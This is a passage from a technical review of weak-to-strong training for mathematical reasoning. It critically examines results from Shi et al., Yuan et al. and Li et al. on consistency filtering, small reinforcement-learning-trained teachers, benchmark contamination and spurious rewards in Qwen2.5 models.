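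| 90% | 80.13% | 32.6% | 68.38% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 78.16% | 22.6% | 67.55% | not reported |

On GSM8K the choice of threshold hardly matters. The loosest setting, 30%, already produces about four fifths of Llama 3's best gain and nearly three quarters of DeepSeek's. At that setting a problem is kept if at least three of its ten answers match, so the filter probably removes few problems and much of the gain probably comes from the vote. Between 60% and 90%, Llama 3's scores differ by three test problems.

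On MATH the threshold matters a great deal. Llama 3 gained nothing at a threshold of 30%, but reached 34.4% at 70%, slightly above the gold ceiling. (The paper's text gives 34.0%, but the PGR again supports the table.) When Shi and colleagues required unanimity, the student dropped to 22.6%. That is 59 problems fewer than at the peak, 23 fewer than after weak fine-tuning with no filter, and 6 fewer than the teacher solved.

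### More accurate labels, easier problems

Shi and colleagues found that raising the filter's threshold made the labels steadily more accurate. But the filter removes hard problems along with wrong answers, because a teacher gives consistent answers mostly on problems that are easy for it. On MATH's difficulty scale from 1 to 5, the training problems averaged 3.48 before filtering and 2.66 at the strictest threshold. Problems at levels 1 and 2 made up a larger share of the set, and those at levels 4 and 5 a smaller one. The mix of subjects also shifted, with counting and probability falling from 10.79% of the problems to 4.31%.

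Shi and colleagues conclude that a student must train on hard problems to do well on hard test problems. They connect this with a theory in which a student extends what it has learned to cases the teacher couldn't label reliably. The rise and fall of Llama 3's MATH scores fits that account. Up to 70%, the student gains more from cleaner labels than it loses from easier problems, but beyond that the loss is greater.

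The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, however, because a stricter threshold also leaves fewer problems, and Shi and colleagues didn't compare the filtered sets with random selections of the same size. Llama 3 lost less than 2 points between thresholds of 70% and 90%, then 10 points in the last step, when the filter required all ten answers to match. The training set may simply have become very small at that point. But a small set doesn't always do much harm, since Llama 2 70B came within about 2 points of its gold ceiling on MATH with only 644 correct solutions from Gemma. If the explanation is right, the losses should fall on problems at difficulty levels 4 and 5, but the paper reports only overall accuracy for each threshold.

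The best threshold was 70% for three of the pairs and 30% for DeepSeek on MATH. In that pair, every threshold from 60% up did worse than no filter, and at 90% the student scored 12.0%, solving only three more problems than its teacher. This is probably because a given threshold is much stricter for a weaker teacher. DeepSeek 7B Chat solves about one MATH problem in nine, so it will seldom reach the same answer seven times out of ten, and will do so only on the easiest problems. A threshold of 30% may have been about as strict for this teacher as 70% was for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

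A threshold that gains 7 points with one teacher loses a little with another, and finding the right one requires a test with known answers, which the experiment is supposed to do without. Shi and colleagues list this among their limitations. They compared the thresholds on the 500 test problems themselves, so the highest of eight noisy scores will usually be somewhat above what the same setting would achieve on a new test. The DeepSeek pair does seem to do better with low thresholds, since the three lowest came out in the same order on the full MATH test of 5,000 problems.

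### Do students need hard problems?

Other studies of training on easy problems have conflicting results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that language models trained on easy data often did well on hard test questions, sometimes as well as models trained on hard data. They add that hard data is more expensive to collect and contains more errors, so easy data can be the better choice even when only hard questions matter. If that held generally, a filter that favours easy problems would do little harm.

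Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are more pessimistic. They ranked the examples in six datasets by how well thousands of language models did on them, without using human judgments of difficulty. Neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved performance across the full range of difficulty, and they recommend training on a mixture. The MATH results for Llama 3 are closer to this view, since the student did best at a threshold that kept some of the harder problems.

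In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran the missing control for chess, changing difficulty while keeping label accuracy the same. Their method filters a teacher's answers with a small neural network that predicts from the teacher's internal activations whether each answer is right. The filter also tends to select easier problems. To measure how much this contributes, they trained students on chess puzzles with the filter's easier mix of difficulties but with labels no more accurate than usual, and compared them with students trained on randomly chosen puzzles. The easier mix raised the scores of students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by 2.7 points each, but lowered the scores of students with 8 and 14 billion parameters by 1.0 and 2.2 points, respectively.

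In chess, easier training data made the larger students slightly worse. But all four students did clearly better, by 3 to 8 points, when trained on the filter's easy puzzles with its accurate labels than when trained on random puzzles. That makes it less likely that difficulty alone explains Llama 3's collapse on MATH, though chess puzzles with a single move as the answer are very different from written solutions.

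Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested their filter on mathematics, where it kept mostly easy problems. A quarter of the 2,749 olympiad problems in the pool had a difficulty rating below 3. With Qwen3 1.7B as the teacher, the filter kept 416 problems, 83% of which were rated below 3. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on this selection scored 22.0% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school competition. The same model scored 19.6% after training on the same number of problems chosen without the filter, and 22.9% with correct labels.

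On MATH, they filtered about 7,500 problems down to 500. The teacher, Gemma 3 1B, solved 43.52% of the test problems, and the student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, solved 45.76% before training. Training on the 500 filtered problems raised the student's score to 51.08%, while training on 500 problems chosen without the filter lowered it to 42.96%.

These students, though, wrote their own solutions instead of copying the teacher's, and received a reward when the final answer matched the teacher's label. A student trained this way keeps its own style of reasoning, whereas one that imitates hundreds of short solutions to easy problems may start to write short solutions to hard problems too. This could explain why strict filtering hurt Llama 3 and helped here, but no experiment has tested it.

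### Putting the discarded problems back

Shi and colleagues try to recover the hard problems in a second stage. The first-stage student writes ten solutions to each discarded problem, and a second threshold removes its low-confidence answers. The researchers then fine-tune the original pretrained student on the remaining solutions and the teacher's filtered solutions. Llama 3's best scores rose to 81.50% on GSM8K and 35.2% on MATH, and DeepSeek's rose to 72.94% and 21.8%. On MATH, the gains over the best first-stage scores were four problems for Llama 3 and three for DeepSeek. For Llama 3 on MATH, only 4 of the 15 reported threshold combinations beat the first-stage student they started from, though Shi and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

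### Training on answers without the reasoning

Shi and colleagues also asked whether a student can surpass its teacher when it sees only final answers. They repeated plain weak fine-tuning with bare answers in place of chain-of-thought solutions. On GSM8K the scores were as follows:

| | Solutions with reasoning | Bare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.8% | 14.6% |
| Student | 75.2% | 13.64% |
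| Gold ceiling | 80.36% | 30.93% |
| PGR | 7.19% | −5.87% |

The caption attributes these results to the DeepSeek models, but the scores with reasoning are the Llama 3 pair's, so the bare-answer scores are presumably Llama 3's too.

The student performed worse than its teacher when it was trained only on final answers. Shi and colleagues argue that a student can learn nothing useful from a wrong answer alone, but if it also sees the reasoning steps, it can still recognise which ones are sound and learn how to divide a problem into parts.

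The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The student beat its teacher by 5 problems out of 1,319 with reasoning and lost by 13 with bare answers. Either difference could be chance, and so could the change from a positive to a negative PGR. The DeepSeek pair would have made a better test, because its student had a 14-point lead, and losing that would be harder to attribute to chance.

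The table does clearly show how much these models depend on writing out their steps. Even the student trained on correct bare answers solved only 30.93% of the problems, 49 points less than with gold solutions that include the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues had found the same kind of drop in a much smaller model. A model that must answer immediately has to do several calculations without writing any of them down, and training on bare answers, right or wrong, doesn't change that.

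It is also unclear how accurate the bare labels were, because Shi and colleagues say only that they constructed them manually. If they cut the reasoning out of the teacher's usual solutions, about three quarters of the labels were right, and the comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning steps. If the teacher answered without reasoning, only about 15% were right, and the student also had far worse answers to learn from.

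The MATH results in this comparison are unusable. For bare answers, the paper lists 14.6% for the teacher and 30.93% for the gold ceiling, the same figures as for GSM8K. A score of 30.93% is impossible on a test of 500 problems, where every score is a multiple of 0.2 points. The paper also lists a student score of 11.4% and a PGR of −31.8%, but the three scores give a PGR of −19.6%. The student may well have fallen below its teacher on MATH too, as Shi and colleagues report, but these numbers can't confirm it. The conference version repeats them.

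## Long reasoning traces from small teachers trained by reinforcement learning

The teachers described so far either learned from gold solutions or were chat models whose makers had chosen the training data. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead chose small teachers trained by reinforcement learning with checked answers. In this method, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those whose final answer matches the known one, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The method requires correct answers but no written solutions.

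GRPO, the algorithm behind these teachers, compares each solution with the model's other solutions to the same problem. Suppose a model tries the problem about Bob's and John's roommates eight times and gets the correct answer, 25, twice. If a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. The two correct solutions are above average, so training raises their probability and lowers that of the other six. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every solution earns the average reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

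Models trained by reinforcement learning tend to write longer solutions, which Yuan and colleagues call reasoning traces. On one of their tests, the untrained 32-billion-parameter student averaged 600 tokens per answer. The same model averaged about 1,120 after reinforcement learning and 1,370 after copying the traces of a much smaller teacher.

### Teachers, students and tests

All the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The main teachers have 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues downloaded them already trained from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection. The students are the pretrained models Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last of which specialises in mathematics.

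Each teacher used greedy decoding to write one solution to every MATH training problem at difficulty levels 3 to 5. The students made five passes through these traces (ten, according to the appendix). Yuan and colleagues trained each student once on all the traces, which is plain weak fine-tuning, and once on only those with the correct final answer.

They tested on the 500-problem MATH subset and four other sets: 675 olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench, 272 undergraduate questions from MinervaMath, 40 problems from the AMC 2023 competition, and 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA. The students sampled one answer per question instead of decoding greedily, which adds some noise to the scores, especially on the 40 AMC problems.

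### Reasoning gap recovered

Yuan and colleagues summarise their results with a measure they call reasoning gap recovered (RGR):

$$\text{RGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{teacher score}}{\text{score of the same student after reinforcement learning} - \text{teacher score}}$$

RGR is calculated like PGR, but its ceiling is a model that learned from its own attempts and the known answers instead of from gold solutions. An RGR of 90% is therefore not comparable with a PGR of 90%. Yuan and colleagues didn't train any student on MATH's gold solutions, so PGR can't be calculated for these experiments.

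The closest comparison to a ceiling set by training on gold solutions is a student trained on LIMO, a separate collection of high-quality reasoning traces. After training on LIMO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 70.4% on MATH, the 14B student 75.6% and the 32B student 75.4%.

These are the MATH results with the small teachers:

| Student (starting score) | Teacher | Teacher score | Student, all traces | Student, correct traces only | Student after reinforcement learning |
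|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B (60.2%) | 0.5B | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| Math-7B (60.2%) | 1.5B | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| 14B (62.2%) | 1.5B | 59.0% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |
| 14B (62.2%) | 7B | 77.8% | 80.0% | 80.8% | 80.6% |
| 32B (60.4%) | 1.5B | 59.0% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 82.2% |
| 32B (60.4%) | 7B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| 32B (60.4%) | 14B | 80.6% | 83.6% | 83.8% | 82.2% |

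The Math-7B student gained 11 points from training on the traces of the 1.5B teacher, which was slightly less accurate than the student itself. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 students made no comparable gain, because they mostly ended up below the scores they had already reached with a good prompt. When the Math-7B student trained only on the correct traces, it came within six problems of the score from reinforcement learning. The paper's headline figure, an RGR of 94%, comes from this result. The figure is about the same when measured from the student's own starting score, since the student gained 18.8 of a possible 20 points.

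That agreement depends on teacher and student having started at nearly the same score. They didn't with the 0.5B teacher, so RGR is misleading there. Training on this teacher's traces lowered the Math-7B student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%, a loss of 41 problems. RGR is still +41% because 52.0% is well above the teacher's 32.2%, but the same result is −41% when measured from the student's starting score.

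RGR also fails when a teacher outscores the ceiling. On the AMC problems, the 7B teacher scored 65.0%, the 14B student scored 60.0% after reinforcement learning (the ceiling), and the 14B student that copied the teacher scored 57.5%. The copying student did worst of the three, yet its RGR is 150% because both differences in the formula are negative. On MinervaMath, the 32B student that copied a 14B teacher scored below both the teacher and the ceiling, yet its RGR was 200%.

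Yuan and colleagues also include these values in their averages. For the 32B student with all of the 14B teacher's traces, they report an average RGR of 135% over the five tests. Averaging the scores first and then applying the formula gives 83%. The plain scores are a better guide than RGR throughout this paper.

### Bigger students and bigger teachers

With the 1.5B teacher, increasing the student's size from 14B to 32B made no difference. Both students scored 70.2% after training on all the teacher's traces and 76.0% after training on only the correct ones. The Math-7B student did slightly better than either, perhaps because of its extra mathematical pretraining. These results resemble those of Llama 2 70B, whose score also depended heavily on which teacher's solutions it was trained on.

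The 32B student scored 70.2% with the 1.5B teacher and 81.6% with the 7B teacher, but Yuan and colleagues report that using a 32B teacher added only another 0.4 points. They conclude that increasing the teacher's strength has diminishing returns and that weak teachers are often sufficient.

But the teachers' own scores level off in the same way. They rise from 59.0% to 77.8% between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but only to 80.6% at 14 billion and 82.2% at 32 billion. The student stopped improving at about the same point as its teachers, so the plateau is not evidence that a student can do without an accurate teacher. The 1.5B teacher's traces were not sufficient for the 32B student, which scored 12 points lower after training on all of them than after reinforcement learning.

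Like Llama 3 8B Instruct, the 7B and 14B teachers are weak only in size. They were more accurate than the untrained 32B student by 17 and 20 points respectively, although after training the student was 3 points above the 14B teacher. Only the 0.5B and 1.5B teachers were less accurate than their students at the start.

### A small teacher that reasons against a large one that doesn't

To find out what makes a good teacher, Yuan and colleagues also had the pretrained Qwen2.5 models write solutions before any reinforcement learning. They report that students did better across four tests with teachers trained by reinforcement learning than with pretrained-only ones, whatever the teacher's size. In the most extreme comparison, the Math-7B student scored 71.2% on MATH after fine-tuning on solutions from the 1.5B teacher trained by reinforcement learning, and 67.2% after fine-tuning on solutions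 from the pretrained-only 32B model, which has 21 times as many parameters.

On MATH the two teachers were about equally accurate, at 59.0% and 60.4%. The 1.5B teacher's student solved 20 more problems than the other student, which would be weak evidence on its own, but it also did better on the other tests. On AMC it scored 52.5% and the other student about 40%, even though the 1.5B teacher solved only 27.5% of the problems and the untrained 32B teacher 42.5%. On MinervaMath it led by about 9 points.

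Yuan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's ability to reason explicitly matters more than its size or accuracy. The evidence supports the claim about size well, but it is weaker for accuracy because the students learned from the teachers' solutions to the training problems, and the paper gives the teachers' accuracy only on the tests. SimpleRL-Zoo trained its models on MATH's training problems, so the 1.5B teacher had probably practised on many of the problems it later wrote traces for. It may well have got more of them right than the untrained 32B model.

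Yang and colleagues avoided this by using different problems for the teacher and the student. Here the problems overlap, so the 1.5B teacher's advantage could arise because its traces are better organised or because more of them are correct. Reporting each teacher's accuracy on the training problems would help to separate these explanations.

Some evidence suggests that traces can help a student even when their answers are wrong. Fine-tuning the Math-7B student on only the 1.5B teacher's traces with wrong answers raised its average over the five tests from 30.71% to 43.77%, compared with 45.57% when it was trained on all traces. Yuan and colleagues write that the wrong traces did better than the full set, but their table shows the opposite.

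### One solution in detail

The paper includes a worked example of a problem that the teacher gets wrong but the student gets right after learning from that teacher. The task is to count the sequences of up to ten sets in which every set is a subset of {1, ..., 10} and is contained in the next, and to give only the last digit of the total.

The correct method goes number by number. In a sequence of $n$ sets, each of the ten numbers can first appear in any of the $n$ sets, or never appear. That makes $n+1$ choices for each number and $(n+1)^{10}$ sequences in all. The total over all lengths is

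$$K = 2^{10} + 3^{10} + \dots + 11^{10},$$

which ends in 5.

The untrained student wrote a short, incorrect argument, followed by Python code it could not run, and then made up the program's output. The teacher found the right formula but took the last digit of $5^{10}$ to be 0 instead of 5, so it answered 0. The trained student answered 5, which Yuan and colleagues describe as keeping the teacher's structure while correcting its arithmetic.

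The student's formula is wrong, however. It counted $n$ choices for each number instead of $n+1$, although it mentioned the possibility that a number never appears, and so it added up

$$1^{10} + 2^{10} + \dots + 10^{10}.$$

This sum has $1^{10}$ where the correct one has $11^{10}$. Both end in 1, so the last digit is correct by luck. The student fixed the teacher's arithmetic error but made a reasoning error that the teacher had not made.

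A single example can't show how often this happens, and neither can the scores, which depend on final answers alone.

### How much depends on known answers

Yuan and colleagues present their method as a way to improve a model without reinforcement learning or expensive demonstrations. That is true of the student's training, but the teachers were trained by reinforcement learning, which checked their answers against known correct ones. The more successful version of the method also used the known answers to remove wrong traces before training the student.

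The second use, filtering, matters most for the weakest teachers. It raised the Math-7B student's MATH score by 17 points with the 0.5B teacher and by 8 with the 1.5B teacher, while the 32B student gained 0.2 points with the 14B teacher. Llama 2 70B had shown the same pattern on grade-school problems, gaining most from filtering when the teacher made the most mistakes. Without filtering, the headline RGR falls from 94% to 58%.

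This limits what the experiment can show about problems that people can't solve, because nobody could filter the traces or train the teacher this way on those problems. One might still train a teacher on easier problems with known answers and have it write traces for harder ones, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test that. Their results are mainly about a cheaper way to train a model when the answers are available.

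### Does the 25-fold saving include the teacher?

Yuan and colleagues report that, for the Math-7B student with the 1.5B teacher, fine-tuning on correct traces took 1/25 as much training time as reinforcement learning and raised performance by 2.92%. This is a relative gain, from an average of 49.32% over the five tests to 50.76%, or about 1.4 points. It comes mostly from the science questions and from AMC, where the difference is two problems.

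The time comparison is between fine-tuning the student and applying reinforcement learning to the same student. It probably excludes the time spent on the teacher's own reinforcement learning, since Yuan and colleagues downloaded the teachers already trained and never say that this time is included. Another version of *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* reports a 10-fold saving for all traces and a 25-fold saving for correct ones. For the 14B student with the 7B teacher, the savings are 13-fold and 17-fold.

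The 25-fold saving leaves out the cost of training the teacher. If the cost of reinforcement learning grew in proportion to model size, training a 1.5B teacher would cost about a fifth as much as training a 7B student directly. Adding that to the cost of fine-tuning would reduce the saving to roughly fourfold. With a 7B teacher and a 14B student, the saving would be less than twofold. The real cost may not grow in proportion to size, and the saving is larger for someone who already has a trained teacher or uses one teacher for many students.

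### Qwen2.5 improves even under random rewards

All the students are Qwen2.5 models, a family that can improve at math even when the training rewards carry little or no information about the correct answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on the 500 MATH problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and assigning rewards by coin toss raised it by 21.4. The wrong-answer and coin-toss rewards mostly failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse.

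Random rewards can change a model because GRPO limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. While the probability is inside these limits, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards cancel out on average. Once it is outside them, GRPO ignores pushes that would move it further away, so only pushes back towards the old value remain.

This limit is lopsided for tokens that the model already strongly prefers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its limits are 0.68 and 1.02, but the upper limit has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the token's probability falls too far, training pushes it back up, but nothing similar holds it down when it rises. Over many updates, the model does more of what it was already inclined to do. When Shao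 and colleagues switched the limit off, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python. Before training, 65% of its MATH answers contained code, which it couldn't run, as in the example about the sets. It got 60.9% of those answers right and 28% of the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more. Without any training, making the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%.

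### Had the models seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen2.5's pretraining data contained the test problems, which is known as contamination. To check for it, they gave models the first part of each problem and recorded how often the models completed the rest word for word.

In one case the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question with "$2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power?" and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question. Given the first 60% of each of the 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem from its first 60%.

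Wu and colleagues then repeated the reward experiment on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model's performance. They infer that random rewards had worked on MATH by bringing out answers the model had memorised.

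Later work hasn't fully settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account and traces the effect to particular layers of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which also studies random rewards, argues that its training data are clean because none of the datasets appears among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That argument doesn't address Wu and colleagues' finding, which concerns the test problems.

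Memorised answers probably don't fully explain the gains either. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it must have learned methods as well as answers. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they attribute the gains to habits from pretraining that GRPO amplifies. They also warn, and the other group agrees, that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in ability.

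### The student's starting score again

A simpler objection casts more doubt on the MATH results. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported starting scores well below those in official releases or standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under a proper evaluation. They suggest that better prompts and answer formats could produce some of the reported gains without any training.

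They didn't examine Yuan and colleagues' paper, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the same model in all of these studies, so its scores on the 500 MATH problems can be set side by side:

| Test set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4% |
| Untrained, with chat template (Wu and colleagues) | 50.6% |
| Untrained (Yuan and colleagues) | 60.2% |
| Untrained, without chat template (Wu and colleagues) | 72.2% |
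| After copying all of the 1.5B teacher's traces (Yuan and colleagues) | 71.2% |
| After copying the correct traces only (Yuan and colleagues) | 79.0% |

A chat template is a set of markers that separates a user's question from the model's reply. Chatbots need it, but a pretrained model may never have learned to handle it. Leaving it out raised the untrained model's score by almost 22 points. Shao and colleagues report in the note *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding even irrelevant text to the prompt gained 19.4 points over Qwen's default.

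Yuan and colleagues credit fine-tuning on all of the 1.5B teacher's traces with an 11-point gain, from 60.2% to 71.2%. But the untrained model scores 72.2% without the template under greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues sampled their answers instead. With sampling, Wu and colleagues' model averaged 68.5%, which would leave the fine-tuned student about 3 points ahead. Either way, most of the apparent gain disappears. A student fine-tuned on only the correct traces still beats the untrained model by 7 to 10 points.

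The starting scores for the larger students are probably too low as well. Yuan and colleagues report 62.2% for the 14B model and 60.4% for the 32B model. Wu and colleagues measured 67.6% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B without a template, and the 32B model, which is from the same generation and has more than four times as many parameters, should not do worse. The gains of about 20 points with the 7B and 14B teachers are therefore probably overstated, though nobody has measured by how much.

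### Which of the results this affects

Contamination puts the absolute scores on MATH and AMC in doubt, including the reinforcement learning scores used as ceilings. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in an 83-problem AMC set, and it completed 42% of the problems word for word. They didn't test the 14B and 32B models that served as students here, but they found similar signs in the newer Qwen3 family, where larger pretrained models completed more MATH problems than smaller ones. There is therefore little reason to expect the larger Qwen2.5 models to be uncontaminated.

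However, both groups studied reinforcement learning, while Yuan and colleagues' students learned by imitation. Copying any orderly solutions would plausibly also bring out memorised answers or old habits. Nobody has run the matching control of fine-tuning the same student on traces with no useful mathematical content.

MinervaMath provides the best evidence that the students learned something more. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on all of the 1.5B teacher's traces raised the student's score from 13.6% to 37.5%, about the same as after reinforcement learning (38.2%). Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of the 272 problems when given the first 60% of the text, which suggests that it hadn't memorized them. Leaving out the chat template doesn't explain the gain either, since Wu and colleagues' untrained model scored only 14.7% without one.

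Part of that gain may still come from presentation. The 0.5B teacher solved only 27 of the MinervaMath problems, but its traces raised the student from 37 correct answers to 73. A teacher that weak can't have taught much undergraduate science. More likely, the student learned to finish its solutions with an answer that the checker could read. The student's starting score on GPQA suggests the same difficulty, since it got 14% on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. The 1.5B teacher's traces raised the MinervaMath total to 102, and those further 29 correct answers are harder to attribute to presentation.

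Comparisons between students with the same starting point are also fairly reliable, because a low starting score or a contaminated test affects both students. These comparisons support the findings that removing wrong traces helps, that the 1.5B teacher is better than the 0.5B one, and that teachers trained by reinforcement learning are better than those without that training. One set of traces might still bring out more memorised answers than another.

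### Other model families

One remedy is to repeat the experiment with students that don't respond to random rewards. The abstract refers to diverse model architectures, but the reported students and teachers are all Qwen2.5 models. Yuan and colleagues left the abstract unchanged when they published the paper at a conference in March 2026. The other version of the paper lists prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B but gives no results for either.

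No direct replication on another model family seems to have appeared. The closest work from 2026 uses Qwen3. In *Allspark* (2026), a small teacher trained by reinforcement learning takes turns writing a solution with a larger student, which receives no training. The method improved accuracy in various settings, but it tests whether a small model can steer a larger one, not whether the larger one learns by copying it. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains the student, Qwen3-8B, with 4B teachers, but not by having it imitate finished traces.

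A replication would need little new work, because SimpleRL-Zoo also includes versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B trained with the same reinforcement learning. Any of them could be the teacher for a larger student from its own family.

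## The same students taught by a small and by a large model

In the earlier experiments, changing the teacher also changed how many of the training solutions were wrong. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) removed most of that difference by using only problems that both a small and a large teacher model had answered correctly. They trained ten students on the small model's solutions and, separately, on the large model's.

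Li and colleagues were mainly interested in small students, but their larger students matter more here because the small teacher is weak relative to them. Comparing the two teachers shows what these students lose by learning from the small model instead of the large one.

### One small teacher and one large one

The main teachers, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, generated solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems. The students were six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and four Llama 3 series models with 1 to 70 billion, all instruction-tuned. Each student was trained for two passes through the solutions.

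The two teachers' solutions differ even when both are correct. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 128, 144 and 480, the large teacher states the three factorisations at once ($2^7$, $2^4 \times 3^2$ and $2^5 \times 3 \times 5$) and takes the lowest power of 2 among them, which is 16. The small teacher reaches the same answer by repeatedly dividing each number by 2, writing a line for each division.

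The tests were MATH, GSM8K, OlympiadBench, the 40 AMC problems from 2023 and the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Li and colleagues report the plain average of the five percentages. That gives the 70 AMC and AIME problems two fifths of the weight, and a single AIME problem moves the average as much as 167 MATH problems. The table therefore also shows the MATH scores.

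| Student | Average, 3B teacher | Average, 72B teacher | Difference | MATH, 3B teacher | MATH, 72B teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.4% | 16.9% | −3.5 | 31.0% | 30.0% | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33.0% | 32.2% | −0.8 | 50.7% | 50.3% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.4% | 39.7% | +0.3 | 60.3% | 57.5% | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.3% | 48.9% | +6.6 | 63.6% | 71.3% | +7.7 |
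| Qwen2.5 14B | 49.9% | 52.9% | +3.0 | 72.8% | 76.4% | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 53.0% | 59.5% | +6.5 | 76.8% | 80.5% | +3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.5% | 16.5% | −1.9 | 29.6% | 29.8% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.2% | 32.8% | +1.6 | 47.9% | 47.4% | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.1% | 25.6% | +0.5 | 37.6% | 37.6% | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 57.6% | +4.3 | 72.2% | 74.5% | +2.3 |

In both families, students with at least 3 billion parameters have a higher average score when taught by the larger model. On MATH alone, the larger teacher becomes better at a larger student size, between 3 and 7 billion parameters for Qwen2.5 and between 8 and 70 billion for Llama.

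The advantage of the small teacher for small students is mostly too slight to trust. Five AMC problems account for 2.5 of the 3.5 points that the 0.5B student lost with the larger teacher. On MATH, four of the five smallest students differed by less than a point between the two teachers, which could be chance even with 5,000 test problems. The fifth, Qwen2.5 3B, did 2.8 points better with the small teacher, but that teacher is Qwen2.5 3B itself, so the student was learning from its own solutions. Llama 2 70B had also done better with its own solutions than with those of most other models.

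The large teacher's advantage for large students is better supported, although a few problems account for most of the average gains. Eight problems from AIME and AMC account for 4.8 of the 32B student's 6.5 points, and seven from AMC account for 3.5 of the 70B student's 4.3. Neither student gained anything from the larger teacher on GSM8K. But on MATH, all four students that are clearly stronger than the 3B teacher scored 2 to 8 points higher with the 72B teacher, even though every solution in the training set ended in the right answer.

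Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit any pattern. After training with either teacher, it scored about 10 points lower on MATH than Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller and presumably less capable model. Something may have gone wrong in its training, so its nearly equal scores with the two teachers are weak evidence about students of its size.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other pairs of teachers, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Gemma 2 9B and 27B. Across all three pairs, the two smallest students averaged worse with the larger teacher, and every student with 7 billion parameters or more averaged at least as well with it. For students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the better teacher depended on the pair. The crossover is therefore a range of student sizes, and no student near it did much better with one teacher than with the other.

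The difference in size between the teachers also matters. The larger Gemma teacher is three times the size of the smaller one, and students with at least 7 billion parameters scored at most 1.3 points higher on MATH when taught by the larger. A strong student seems to lose little when its teacher is only somewhat smaller than the best one available.

### Long reasoning is a separate comparison

The paper also compares long and short reasoning. This comparison is easy to confuse with the one between small and large teachers because both have a crossover at about the same student size, but here the teachers are equally large. QwQ-32B-Preview, which checks and revises its work as it goes, wrote the long solutions, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones.

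All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer averaged better with short solutions, and all five larger ones with long solutions. The 32B student gained 13.7 points on average from long solutions, and its AIME score rose from 10% to 40%. This is the paper's most striking result for a large student, but it concerns the kind of reasoning the teacher writes, not the teacher's size.

The short-reasoning teacher does supply a third point on the scale of teacher size, though. These are the MATH scores of the four larger students that learned properly:

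| Student | 3B teacher | 32B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.8% | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8% | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2% | 74.9% | 74.5% |

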